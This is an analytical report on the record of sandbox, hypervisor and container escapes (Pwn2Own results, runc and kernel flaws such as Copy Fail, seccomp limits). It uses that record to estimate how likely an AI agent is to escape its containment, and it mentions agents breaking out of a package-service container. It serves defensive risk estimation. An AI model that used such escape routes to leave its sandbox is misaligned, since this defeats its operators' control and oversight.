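A contestant who attacks a browser starts with less access than one who attacks a virtual machine. The attacker has only a web page at first, and must use it to take over the renderer before attacking the sandbox around it. The attacker may then escape through the browser's privileged processes, an operating system service, or the kernel. The next table counts all three routes as escapes, and its last column covers entries that stopped at the renderer. The two chains that went on to escape VMware appear only in the earlier table.

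| Year | Escape attempts | Full wins | Partial wins | Failures | Prizes for escapes | Renderer-only entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 3 | $408,000 | none |
| 2018 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | $240,000 | none |
| 2019 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | $240,000 | none |
| 2020 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $70,000 | none |
| 2021 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $100,000 | 1 win |
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $100,000 | 1 win |
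| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 | none |
| 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $100,000 | 5 wins |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 | 2 wins |
| 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $175,000 | 2 failures |
| All | 29 | 21 | 3 | 5 | $1,433,000 | 9 wins, 2 failures |

Two entries were hard to classify. In 2017 the organisers disqualified a Tencent team because another team had already reported its flaws. That would now count as a collision, so the table records the entry as a partial win. *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2022* (Childs, 2022) lists two flaws in Mozilla's Firefox without stating how far they reached. The table treats that entry as an escape because the entry earned $100,000, twice what an exploit for Safari earned the same day.

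Contestants attempted 24 full escapes in the first three years and only five in the next seven. A rule change explains part of the drop. Until 2020, an entry against Chrome or Edge had to include an escape. From 2021, contestants could enter with a renderer exploit alone, for which Gorenc offered $50,000. He offered $150,000 for an exploit that also got past the sandbox or took over the Windows kernel.

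The rules don't explain why contestants kept passing up the larger prize. In 2024, five entries targeted only the renderer of Chrome, Edge or Safari. *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2024* (Childs, 2024) lists one browser entry with a sandbox escape that year, Manfred Paul's successful attack on Firefox. In 2025, two contestants won $50,000 each for breaking Firefox's renderer. *Hackers Earn Over $1 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Kovacs, 2025) notes that a sandbox escape would have doubled their prizes. Some contestants may have had an escape and saved it for another buyer, but more likely most of them didn't have one, which would mean that the sandbox was harder to break than the renderer.

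Chrome's record is the most impressive but also the easiest to overrate. Only one entry in these ten contests, from a Tencent team in 2017, tried to escape Chrome completely, and according to Childs the team couldn't get its exploit chain to work in time. Since then contestants have brought only renderer exploits for Chrome, and in most years nobody targeted it. Contest results also don't cover attacks by criminals and spies, and the chain against Chrome on Android phones described earlier shows that some of them can escape it.

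At Berlin in 2026, Orange Tsai of the Taiwanese security company DEVCORE won $175,000 for escaping Edge's sandbox with four logic errors. A logic error is a mistake in the steps a program follows rather than in how it handles memory. Microsoft has built Edge on Chromium, the same code base as Chrome, since 2020. Childs doesn't identify the components involved, so the flaws could have been in the shared code or in something Microsoft added.

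Tsai's entry was the only successful attack on a browser in the contest. Three contestants registered to attack only Firefox's renderer and two to attack only Safari's, so none of them had to escape a sandbox. Three of the five withdrew, and Childs records that the other two ran out of time.

### Which parts failed

Childs usually names the class of flaw in a hypervisor but not the component, so the contest results do not show which parts of a virtual machine fail most often. Vendors' advisories and independent disclosures are more helpful. In most cases where the component is public, it is something the host provides to the guest, such as an emulated device or a shared folder.

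The network card in Thach's 2026 escape is one example. The best-known is VENOM, a flaw in QEMU's virtual floppy disk controller that Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike disclosed in 2015. It was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold. Few people needed a floppy disk in a virtual machine by then, but the code had been in QEMU since 2004 and guests could still reach it. The Xen and KVM hypervisors relied on QEMU for emulated devices, so the flaw exposed users of both.

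Attackers have also exploited hypervisor flaws outside contests. In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, fixed three flaws in its virtual machine products and warned that attackers had apparently already exploited them. One was a race condition in the interface a virtual machine uses to communicate with its host. Another leaked memory through the feature that shares folders between the two. The third allowed an attacker who already controlled ESXi's process for the virtual machine to break out of that process's own sandbox. Pwn2Own contestants first escaped ESXi in May 2025, after these attacks, so ESXi's clean record at the contest until then was weak evidence of what attackers could do. Google's yearly count of exploited zero-days covers all kinds of software, so it doesn't measure sandbox escapes.

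The operator decides how many devices a guest can reach. For 2026 the Zero Day Initiative excluded several optional components from its virtual machine targets, including accelerated 3D graphics, an old type of network adapter and a storage adapter for Fibre Channel, so the results apply to machines without those parts. A company that gives its agent a virtual machine with accelerated graphics has a larger attack surface than the contestants faced, and it can't cite their failed attempts as evidence that its own machine is secure.

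KVM's 16-year-old flaw is the main exception to the pattern of flaws in virtual devices. It was in the hypervisor's core, which Google and others had examined for years. Old code may have been examined closely, but VENOM and Januscape both show that a flaw can survive for over a decade in software that thousands of companies depend on.

In browsers, the failures more closely match the weak points of Chromium's design, which are the privileged helper processes and the operating system underneath. Seven of the 16 full wins between 2017 and 2019 went through the Windows kernel, which Chromium's developers concede they can't fully close off from sandboxed code. Two of the 2017 wins against Safari went through WindowServer, the privileged macOS process that draws the screen. A renderer needs some way to display its output, so the designers could not simply cut that connection.

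Manfred Paul's escape from Firefox in 2024 used what Childs calls an exposed dangerous function, a privileged operation that code could call but should not have been able to reach. An agent's package service or file-sharing helper poses the same problem because it must accept requests from software that its operator doesn't trust, and any request it accepts becomes part of the attack surface.

### One flaw or several

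All 21 full wins against browsers used at least two flaws, and some used many more. *Welcome to Pwn2Own 2020* (Childs, 2020) reports that a team from Georgia Tech used six to take over a Mac through Safari. By contrast, Childs lists only one flaw for 11 of the 26 full wins against virtual machines, including both of Thach's escapes from ESXi. *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2019* (Childs, 2019) describes a newcomer who escaped from VirtualBox with one integer underflow on the same day that Cama and Zhu escaped with a different underflow and a race condition.

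This doesn't mean a hypervisor is weaker than a browser sandbox, because the virtual machine contestant already has code running inside and needs to cross only the last boundary. The payroll company's agent starts from the same position, so the virtual machine results are the better human comparison for it, though the company's extra container is a layer the contestants didn't have to cross.

The number of flaws is also a poor guide to the effort an escape requires, since a single flaw may take months to find and exploit reliably.

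### Memory errors and logic errors

Memory errors dominate the virtual machine results. The posts repeatedly describe overflows, out-of-bounds writes and "use-after-free" flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Childs names a plain logic error in only one of the 26 full wins, Sunjoo Park's 2021 escape from Parallels.

Browser escapes are more mixed, and the recent ones rely less on memory errors. The 2022 attack on Firefox relied on faulty input checks and on changing the template from which a program builds its objects. In 2024 Paul used a memory error to take over Firefox's renderer, but then escaped through the exposed function. In 2026 Tsai used only logic errors against Edge. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, especially since two of them were Paul's, but they show that attackers could get past a modern browser sandbox without corrupting the privileged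 side's memory.

Adobe Reader, which also confines the documents it opens, has had a similar failure. *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2023* (Childs, 2023) describes a chain of six logic errors that escaped Reader's sandbox and bypassed a list of forbidden functions. The chain exploited several failed patches for problems that Adobe's developers thought they had fixed.

Memory-safe languages, such as the Go used for gVisor's kernel, would therefore remove many of the flaws that have let people escape virtual machines. They would not help when a privileged program works as written but grants a request it should have refused, as happened with the upload from Claude Cowork's workspace.

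Pwn2Own first tested coding agents' own sandboxes in 2026, and 10 of the 11 entries against Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude products succeeded. Five of the 10, including all four against Anthropic's products, used flaws that somebody had already reported. The Zero Day Initiative's rules required each entry to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a code repository, and then run code outside the product's sandbox and permission limits. The products kept their default settings, and tricking the model with a prompt was not enough by itself.

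Childs describes one Codex flaw as a failure to neutralise special characters in its input and another as a setting that an outsider could control. Neither is a memory error. These results concern outside attackers who use the agent as a way in, so they don't show that a model would find the same flaws by itself, although it would be on the side of the boundary where it could try.

### What hardening changed

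Browser makers' defences have forced attackers to do more work. In 2024 Edouard Bochin and Tao Yan of Palo Alto Networks used a memory error in Chrome and Edge, but they also needed a new technique to defeat the hardening of V8, the engine that runs a page's JavaScript. Paul likewise needed a way past pointer authentication, a feature of Apple's processors that detects tampered addresses, to run code in Safari. All three succeeded, but when Bochin and Yan returned in 2026 to attack Safari's renderer, they couldn't get their exploit to work in time.

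In 2017 a Tencent team fully escaped Edge with two flaws and won $80,000, while Tsai used four in 2026. The comparison is rough because Microsoft replaced most of the browser's code between those dates and different attackers choose different routes, so the extra two flaws may owe as much to the route as to the defences. Some earlier winning escapes went through the Windows kernel, but none of the five browser escapes after 2019 did.

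The virtual machine results show no comparable sign of progress. A single flaw was enough to escape from ESXi in 2025 and 2026, and from VirtualBox in 2019, 2024 and 2025. Childs attributes one of the 2025 VirtualBox escapes to a single integer overflow, the same class of flaw that Thach used to escape from ESXi the next day.

Childs reports that several contestants withdrew at the last minute in 2018, some of them because vendors had released security updates the day before. A patch can disable an exploit overnight, so a result about a boundary applies only to the version tested. Vendors also patch at different speeds. Mozilla fixed both Firefox flaws from the 2025 contest on the day it learned of them, while VMware's customers waited 74 days for a fix in 2026.

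Some defences only lower the chance that a given try succeeds. In 2019 Cama and Zhu's escape from Safari's sandbox failed and restarted repeatedly until it worked, which took nearly all the time they had. A contestant now gets ten minutes for each try. The payroll company's agent could keep trying for eight hours overnight unless a monitor notices the crashes and stops it.

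## The record of escapes from containers and system-call filters

The contest results above cover the payroll company's virtual machine better than the container inside it, which can fail in different ways. An attacker can escape a container through a weakness in any one of the kernel it shares with everything else on the machine, the runtime (the software that sets up and starts the container), and the settings its operator chose.

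### Kernel exploits that Google paid for

In 2020 Google began paying researchers to attack Google Kubernetes Engine, its service for running customers' containers across many machines, and the Linux kernel underneath. In the programme, called kCTF, researchers proved that an attack had worked by capturing a flag. The top reward rose from $50,000 in 2021 to $133,000 in August 2022. By June 2023, researchers had submitted 42 kernel exploits and Google had paid $1.8 million.

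In the last year of that period, 60% of the submissions exploited io_uring, the fast input and output interface that Docker now blocks. Google paid around $1 million for io_uring exploits. It had built experimental defences against the most common exploitation techniques, and every submission that got past them used a flaw in io_uring. Google's engineers decided that the interface was safe "only for use by trusted components".

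Koczka (2023) reports in *Re: Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits* that Google responded to the exploits by disabling io_uring in ChromeOS and on its production servers. On Android, it used a seccomp filter to keep apps from using io_uring. Google was still looking into disabling io_uring by default in GKE Autopilot, the version of Google Kubernetes Engine in which Google manages the machines.

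As with other bounties, these figures leave out everyone who tried and failed. The 60% may also partly reflect researchers' tendency to look where others have just found something. Switching io_uring off was sensible, but it wouldn't necessarily have cut successful attacks by 60%, because researchers could move on to other parts of the kernel.

kernelCTF, which replaced kCTF's kernel rewards in 2023, disables io_uring on its main target. Google also planned to disable nftables, which filters network traffic, on that target's newer kernels. In 2025, a team called Crusaders of Rust still beat every kernelCTF target and the Debian 12 operating system with a single zero-day. The flaw was a use-after-free in the kernel's network packet scheduler, and the exploit earned $82,000, according to *Exploiting the CVE-2025-21756 1-day vulnerability*, a page that collects kernel research. One of the kernelCTF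 targets runs Google's experimental defences, so attackers no longer need io_uring to beat those defences.

A single exploit can't establish an escape rate, and a count of kernelCTF payments would be a poor estimate of one. The count could be too low because Google pays only for the first exploit against each release of its main target, however many people could have broken it. It could also be too high because kernelCTF tests the kernel rather than a complete container, and a container's usual system-call filter would stop some winning exploits. In a more direct example, a STAR Labs team at Pwn2Own in 2025 escaped from Docker Desktop through a use-after-free in the Linux kernel and won $60,000.

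### The Linux flaws of spring 2026

On 29 April 2026 the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that lets ordinary programs use its cryptographic functions. The flaw allows local privilege escalation, meaning that someone who can already run code on a machine can become root. Schneier calls it the worst Linux vulnerability in years and lists AI agents with shell access among the software it endangers (*Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability*, 2026).

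Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory, and all the containers on a host share those copies. The Copy Fail vulnerability lets a program change the in-memory copy of a file it only has permission to read. A change in one container can therefore affect other containers and the host. The file on disk stays the same, so tools that check disks for tampering don't detect the change. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), the cause is a logic flaw, and the attack works reliably without lucky timing.

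The flaw had been in Linux since 2017. Taeyang Lee of Theori had the idea of where to look, and the company's AI tool then searched the kernel's whole cryptographic subsystem in about an hour, according to Xint, the team behind the tool. This is relevant to the probability *a* that an agent can find a weakness, though the tool started from an expert's hint and had no sandbox to work around. An agent tested in a patched container in March 2026 would have been running on a kernel with a reliable escape route, which it might have found.

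Accounts disagree about how ready defenders were. Xint says it held the exploit back for a month while Linux distributions prepared patches, and that the major patches were out by then. Docker (2026) says most distributions were still vulnerable and had no fix ready on the day of disclosure. Google's experience fits Docker's account better, because its engineers were still building the patch into GKE on 30 April and released it on 4 May. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned on 1 May that a working exploit was already in the wild. For a few days, an operator who had installed every available update could still have had an exposed kernel.

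Copy Fail crossed container boundaries. Miggo's *GHSA-m38g-vww2-mvgx* describes how someone with only permission to start a container could take over the host as root on Talos Linux, an operating system built for Kubernetes. One route goes through another, more privileged container on the same machine, so an operator who has locked down the agent's container also needs to check the other containers running there.

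Dirty Frag followed on 7 May. Hyunwoo Kim, who also found the KVM flaw Januscape, published it before any distribution had a patch, and said that someone had broken the agreed period of secrecy. Dirty Frag consists of two flaws, one in the kernel's support for encrypted network traffic and one in a protocol used by a distributed file system. The evidence that it crosses container boundaries is a little weaker. Canonical's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) says that it may allow container escapes, but that nobody had published an exploit that did so. Google described both flaws as container breakout vulnerabilities.

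More flaws appeared over the next few weeks. Google also classed Fragnesia, another flaw in the network encryption code, as a container breakout. Stanescu (2026) explains in *DirtyClone Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability fixes available* that DirtyClone affected the same components. The Hacker News (2026) reported the release of exploit code for DirtyDecrypt on 19 May, the same day that PinTheft became public. All of these flaws can give a local user root, but this doesn't prove that DirtyDecrypt and PinTheft also let an attacker out of a container, because the container's filter may block the kernel feature that an exploit needs.

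### How system-call filters fail

A seccomp filter can check which system call a program is making and any numbers passed as arguments, but it cannot read data in memory that an argument points to.

The simplest failure is a filter that allows a call into flawed code. Before Copy Fail, Docker's default filter let containers open the kernel's cryptographic sockets because nobody had a strong reason to forbid it. Schneier notes that Kubernetes' default filter also allowed these sockets, and that even the strictest of Kubernetes' standard security policies did not block the attack. Operators who had followed the published hardening advice were therefore still exposed unless they had written their own tighter filter.

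Docker's attempts to close the gap show that a filter also can't always detect what a program is doing. Its engineers first blocked the usual call for opening these sockets. Linux has an older call that can also open them, but it keeps the details in memory, where the filter can't read them. The engineers could not block only the dangerous uses of that call, so they blocked it entirely. This cut off network access for many 32-bit programs, including some games and older software, and they had to withdraw the block.

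In the next release, they added rules for AppArmor and SELinux, two security modules that check a request when the kernel creates the socket, whichever call the program used. The rules work only on hosts that run one of these modules, so on other hosts the older call stays open until somebody patches the kernel.

io_uring causes a similar problem, except that here the interface is newer than many of the filters. A program puts its requests in memory that it shares with the kernel, and the kernel carries them out without a separate system call for each one. A filter that forbids a particular call won't notice the same operation when it arrives through io_uring. Operators therefore have a reason to block the whole interface, even if its developers fix every known flaw in it.

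Tighter filters help, but attackers have got through those as well. Chrome's renderer has far fewer rights than a typical container, but in 2025 Jann Horn described how an attacker who controlled the renderer could take over the Linux kernel. The attack exploited a use-after-free bug in the sockets that programs on the same machine use to communicate.

### How much the filters helped

People have long argued about whether containers are less secure than virtual machines, but nobody had compared the two quantitatively, according to Hansen Partnership's blog, which proposed a way to do so. GKE's security bulletins offer a small natural experiment, because Google reports how each flaw affected customers with different settings.

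GKE clusters, which are groups of machines, come in two main forms. In Standard clusters, customers make more of the security decisions, including whether to turn on the default seccomp filter. In Autopilot clusters, the filter is on unless the customer removes it. Customers can also choose GKE Sandbox, which runs their containers in gVisor. The table covers six bulletins on kernel flaws from Google Cloud's *GKE* (2026).

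| Bulletin | Flaw | Standard | Autopilot with default settings | gVisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April | CVE-2025-38248 | Affected | Not affected | Not affected |
| 30 April | CVE-2026-23274 | Affected | Not affected | Not affected |
| 30 April | Copy Fail | Affected | Affected | Not affected |
| 1 May | CVE-2026-23351 | Affected | Not affected | Not affected |
| 11 May | Dirty Frag | Affected | Not affected | Not affected |
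| 14 May | Fragnesia | Affected on Ubuntu machines only | Not affected | Not affected |

Autopilot's default settings protected customers in four of the six cases. Fragnesia is not evidence for or against the filter, because Google's own operating system was not vulnerable to it. Only Copy Fail got through the default settings.

The default system-call filter protects against the first Dirty Frag flaw, which is in the network encryption code. To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs the right to administer a network. An ordinary process can get that right by creating a new user namespace, where it counts as root, but the filter blocks the call that creates one. The second flaw posed no danger on Google's operating system because its engineers had left out the affected component.

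The filter also gave Autopilot customers some protection before a fix was available. Google first listed GKE versions with a fix for Dirty Frag on 24 June, 44 days after its bulletin. Until then, Standard customers without the filter had to rely on other workarounds.

Six bulletins from less than three weeks are a small sample, so four out of six is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a filter will stop the next flaw. The bulletins also record whether a product was exposed, not whether anyone attacked it. gVisor's perfect score is impressive, but the flaws listed are in the Linux kernel, which gVisor is designed to keep containers away from, so a list of gVisor's own flaws would be a harder test.

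### Flaws in the runtime

The container runtime is an attractive target because it works on both sides of the boundary. It usually runs as root on the host, and it must handle files and settings that may come from an attacker. A bug in the runtime can let an attacker escape even if the kernel has no flaws.

Docker and Kubernetes normally start containers with a program called runc. In 2019 its maintainers fixed a flaw that let a malicious container overwrite the host's copy of runc. In 2024 they fixed another, which left a container with access to a directory on the host. They disclosed three more in November 2025, all involving poor checks on the files that runc mounts or writes to while it prepares a container. Most of runc is written in Go, the memory-safe language that gVisor also uses, but this didn't prevent the flaws because none of them was a memory error.

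An attacker generally needs runc to be starting a container or running a new command inside one. An agent already inside a container can't start containers, but the software that operates it often uses the runtime to launch each of its shell commands separately. Over an eight-hour trial, runc might enter the container hundreds of times, and by then the agent controls most of the files there. The 2019 flaw was dangerous in this situation.

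In June 2026, Google warned GKE customers about five flaws in containerd, the program that manages containers on each machine and calls on runc to start them. Three were critical by the containerd project's standards, and at least one could let an attacker run commands on the host. The flaws affected both Standard and Autopilot clusters. gVisor did not protect against the ones that could compromise the host, because containerd acts on a container's settings before gVisor starts. Google lowered its rating from critical to high because the attacker needs permission to create containers. The payroll company's agent lacks that permission, but a coding agent that builds and tests containers might have it.

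Tools that build containers also belong to this part of the boundary. Moore (2026), in *Why Kubernetes Security Comes Down to Linux Security*, cites a 2024 flaw in Buildah and Podman that let a container reach the host's files while the tool was building it.

Containers that need a graphics processor, as many AI workloads do, usually connect to it through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Researchers at the security company Wiz reported an escape through the toolkit in 2024, and NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete. Wiz exploited the toolkit again at Pwn2Own Berlin in 2025. A year later, Childs reports, a researcher from IBM's X-Force team known as chompie exploited it with a single flaw and won $50,000. A second team, from Interrupt Labs, couldn't get its exploit to work in time. Two successful contest entries in two years is a poor record for software that so many AI companies run. An operator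 whose agent doesn't need a graphics processor can avoid the risk by leaving the toolkit out.

### Wrong settings

iximiuz Labs' *Are user namespaces good for your health?* puts operator error first in its list of the main ways out of a container. The worst errors remove the boundary almost completely. A "privileged" container has nearly all of root's powers and access to the host's devices, and Docker doesn't apply its usual filter to it. An exposed Docker daemon, like the one in OpenAI's 2024 test, is as dangerous, because a container that can reach it can start a privileged container of its own.

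Smaller changes can also undo a container's protection. In three of the cases in the table, Google warned that Autopilot customers might be vulnerable if they had turned off the seccomp filter or given a container the right to administer networks. An evaluator might well grant that right to an agent in a hacking test so that its network tools work. The test result would then apply to a weaker container than the one the operator plans to deploy.

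Some settings, such as user namespaces, are hard to classify as right or wrong. User namespaces let a process be root inside its container but an ordinary user outside it, so it has less power if it escapes. But they may also give the process access to parts of the kernel that ordinary users can't reach, and iximiuz Labs worries that this larger attack surface may outweigh the benefit. Google's bulletin on Dirty Frag supports that worry, at least where the process can create new namespaces. An operator can reduce the risk by setting up the namespace before the agent starts and having the system-call filter block requests for another.

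It is hard to say how common the serious mistakes are. Security companies publish counts of risky containers among their own customers, who are not a random sample. Many of these counts are of containers that run as root, which is a much less serious mistake than running a privileged container. Evaluators don't need a survey because they can inspect the settings on their own machines. They can't check for an unknown kernel flaw this way, so a wrong setting should be the easiest of these weaknesses to rule out before a trial.

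### How far to trust a container

The US National Security Agency advised in *Mitigating Cloud Vulnerabilities* (2020) that containers isolate software less securely than virtual machines because they share a kernel. It added that cloud companies offer technologies to help with this. In its 2026 bulletins on Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, Google more bluntly told customers not to rely on containers as a security boundary, because container breakouts "are very common". Google recommends its own gVisor service instead, so it has an interest in giving this advice, but the evidence in these cases supported the advice.

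The best argument for containers is that most of the flaws above depended on something a careful operator could have removed. The operator can turn on the default filter, refuse extra rights, run programs as an ordinary user, add AppArmor or SELinux, and keep the daemon's socket out of reach. Docker's engineers also point out that updating the container software is often quicker than waiting for a new kernel, and that one update protects every container on the host. Virtual machines have had serious flaws too, and a well-configured container may well be safer than an unpatched hypervisor.

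Copy Fail is the main reason to doubt that this is enough for an agent with a shell. It worked against both default settings and a strict standard policy, and the flaw went unnoticed in the kernel for about nine years. A virtual machine would have contained the damage because, according to the CERT Coordination Center, an attacker could use Copy Fail to take over the kernel inside the virtual machine but not to reach the host.

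This is a good reason for the payroll company to keep the virtual machine and also harden the container inside it. Many attacks on a hypervisor require control of the guest's kernel, so an agent stuck in its container would have fewer ways to attack the hypervisor. The package service, whose container OpenAI's agents escaped in July, needs the same care. If the payroll company runs its own package service in an ordinary container on the host, an agent that took over the service would need only one kernel flaw to reach the host, without attacking the hypervisor.

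## Turning the record into a base rate

A base rate is how often a kind of boundary has been broken per unit of exposure, such as a year or a contest attempt. To calculate one, an evaluator needs to define what counts as a break and which group of attackers was trying. Published figures usually leave out the attackers. This matters because two escapes found by five people mean something very different from two found by five hundred.

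Suppose the payroll company runs its agent's virtual machines on VMware's ESXi, and the engineers want a starting value for *w*, the probability that there is a weakness the agent can reach. ESXi's public record is short enough to count by hand.

### One hypervisor, counted three ways

Contestants at Pwn2Own attacked ESXi five times between 2024 and 2026. Two escaped with new flaws, and a third escaped partly with a flaw from an earlier entry, for a success rate of 60%. Because there were only five attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. If the true rate were 15%, three or more successes would still occur about one time in 40. If it were 95%, three or fewer would be about as rare.

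To calculate a rate per product-year, I used the 2.92 years between January 2024 and November 2026. There were at least four publicly known escapes in that period, or about 1.4 a year. Three were at Pwn2Own, and the fourth was a set of flaws that Broadcom said in March 2025 had apparently been exploited by attackers. Such counts are usually modeled with a Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently at a steady rate. Under this model, four events are compatible with an expected number between 1.1 and 10.2, or 0.4 to 3.5 a year.

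Only one of the four was an attack outside a contest. The same arithmetic gives 0.34 exploited escapes a year.

| Unit | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest attempt | 3 in 5 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| Product-year, all publicly known escapes | 4 in 2.92 years | 1.4 a year | 0.4 to 3.5 |
| Product-year, exploited escapes only | 1 in 2.92 years | 0.34 a year | 0.01 to 1.9 |

ESXi fails more than half the time against people who arrive with an exploit. People who look for escapes and publish them find more than one a year, and attackers are caught using one about once every three years. None of these rates is the chance that a particular customer suffers an escape, which must be far lower because attackers don't use every exploit on everyone.

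The rate also depends on the period chosen. Pwn2Own was already offering a prize for ESXi in 2021, and the same four escapes spread over the years since then would average only 0.7 a year. But four is a minimum, because it leaves out any escapes shown at other contests or reported privately to VMware.

### What the counts leave out

Because contest teams rarely enter without a working exploit, the 60% leaves out the teams that looked at ESXi and gave up. Nobody knows how many did. If 20 capable teams (an invented number) had looked in each of the three years, the rate would be three successes in 60 team-years, or 5%.

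The attempts weren't independent either. Three of the five came from one company, STAR Labs, and one of its researchers, Nguyen Hoang Thach, was responsible for both full wins. If Thach had spent those years on another product, ESXi might have no full wins. The contest as a whole is nearly as concentrated, with two teams taking 58% of the prize money in Berlin in 2026, by Childs's figures. The confidence intervals above don't account for this dependence, so they are too narrow.

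Failures under a time limit, by contrast, can make the rate too low. If both failed entries relied on real flaws, then all five contestants had found a way in.

Hyper-V has had no attempts, so its unclaimed prize gives an undefined success rate, not a rate of zero. As with KVM in 2026, the lack of attempts may reflect a low prize or a buyer who pays more for exploits, rather than a target that is hard to escape.

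Secret exploits are missing from all three counts. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) quotes a finding by the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that attackers began using most of 2023's top exploited flaws before a fix existed, compared with under half in 2022. The public count therefore lags behind what attackers have. It also misses flaws that developers fix without announcing them. Bommarito (2026), in *The Scrutiny Gradient*, examined 22 code repositories that make up the base of a Linux system and found that only 5.6% of security-relevant changes got a CVE number. Many of the rest probably closed nothing an attacker could have used to leave a sandbox, but we can't tell which from a count of CVEs.

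Finally, one new component can account for most of a year's exploits. When 60% of the kernel exploits submitted to Google used io_uring, that year's total was a poor forecast for a kernel with io_uring disabled or one that had just gained another new interface.

### How long flaws stay hidden

These biases are too large and varied to correct one at a time. Other research estimates *w* more directly by measuring how long flaws survive before anyone finds them.

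*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, draws on rare access to the stock of a private group that develops exploits, some of them for governments. It covers 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, of which 127 had usable dates and a clear status. On average, 6.9 years passed between the group finding a flaw and someone else making it public, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. For a quarter of the exploits the gap was less than 18 months, and for another quarter it was more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the platform reliably predicted how long an exploit would last.

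Many of the exploits were still secret when the study ended, so the average is an extrapolation. The group held back 20 to 30 exploits as too sensitive. If those were still in use, leaving them out probably made the estimate a little too short.

That clock starts when a skilled group finds the flaw, which may already be old by then. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measures from the change that introduced the flaw to the fix. It covers 5,914 CVEs in 11 open-source projects, using an automated method checked against 1,171 flaws of known origin. Flaws lasted about four years on average, with project averages ranging from about two years in Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. These estimates differ by an order of magnitude from those of earlier large-scale work, which had produced only lower bounds, but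 they agree with smaller studies of Linux. *Security bug lifetime* (kees, 2016) cites a 2010 analysis that put the life of a kernel security flaw at roughly five years, and Bommarito's median is 4.7 years.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, which means a flaw that has stayed hidden for ten years is no more likely to be found in the next year than one that has stayed hidden for one. If the average lifetime is four years, a hidden flaw has about a 22% chance of being found in any given year. About one flaw in ten would last at least nine years, as Copy Fail did, and one in 55 would last at least 16, as the KVM flaw Januscape did. Among thousands of flaws, dozens would last that long. These figures are on the low side, because no sample includes flaws that nobody has found yet.

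Researchers have disagreed about whether old code runs out of flaws. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* found no convincing fall in the rate of reports for three of four operating systems. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) revisited the question with better dates, using OpenBSD, whose developers cared unusually about security. It counted 140 vulnerabilities in 7.5 years, or about 19 per product-year, of which 87 had been present from the start of the study. Reports of those original flaws fell from 58 in the first half to 28 in the second, and half of those flaws took at least 2.6 years to surface. The best-fitting model estimated that 67.6% of the original flaws had been found, which would leave about 42.

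The drop might mean that flaws were running out, or that fewer people were looking for them. Ozment and Schechter say they couldn't measure how much effort went into the search. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox. They also found that fewer flaws remained in both over time, but that developers' new code wasn't necessarily safer than their old code. A boundary whose code keeps changing therefore gains new flaws even as old ones are fixed.

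### How often two people find the same flaw

If independent searchers kept finding the same flaws, fixing each reported flaw would often remove one that an attacker had also found. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked for duplicate reports among 2,679 serious vulnerabilities and found that two or more parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. These figures are corrected from the paper's first version, which had counted cases where Google's automated testing system reported the same flaw twice. Fixing this and similar errors lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

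Ablon and Bogart's figure is much lower. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.8% of the private group's stock of flaws in a typical year, and only 0.9% in a typical 90 days. Herr and colleagues had estimated that 9.5% of Chrome flaws and 20.2% of Android flaws are rediscovered within three months, and they disputed that so few are rediscovered so quickly.

Much of the gap arises because the two studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw to its maker, and these parties often use the same tools and find the same easy flaws. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that one expert group was keeping secret. Their 5.8% also seems low given their own finding that a quarter of exploits were dead within 18 months. It is the median of yearly percentages that varied a great deal, so a few years with high rates hardly affect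 it. Herr and colleagues' rates are probably too low, since people stop reporting a flaw once a fix is out.

On either set of numbers, most flaws that one party finds stay unknown to the others for a long time. Ablon and Bogart point out that this could be because flaws are plentiful or because each is very hard to find. For VirtualBox, it seems more likely that flaws are plentiful, because the winning entries of 2024 did not overlap.

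### The odds that a patched boundary has a flaw today

The engineers can estimate the number of hidden flaws by multiplying the discovery rate by the average number of years a flaw lasts. This assumes the number is steady, with new flaws arriving as fast as old ones are discovered. At 1.4 discoveries a year and a lifetime of four years, ESXi would have about 5.5 hidden flaws, each enough for an escape. If the number follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that there are none is about 0.4%.

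This estimate is shaky because the lifetime comes from open-source projects, which ESXi isn't, and the calculation treats each escape as one flaw. The low end of the interval, 0.37 a year, and Chromium's two-year lifetime give an expected 0.75 flaws and a 53% chance of at least one. The contest results are a cruder check that doesn't depend on the model. Contestants escaped from ESXi with its latest patches installed in both May 2025 and May 2026.

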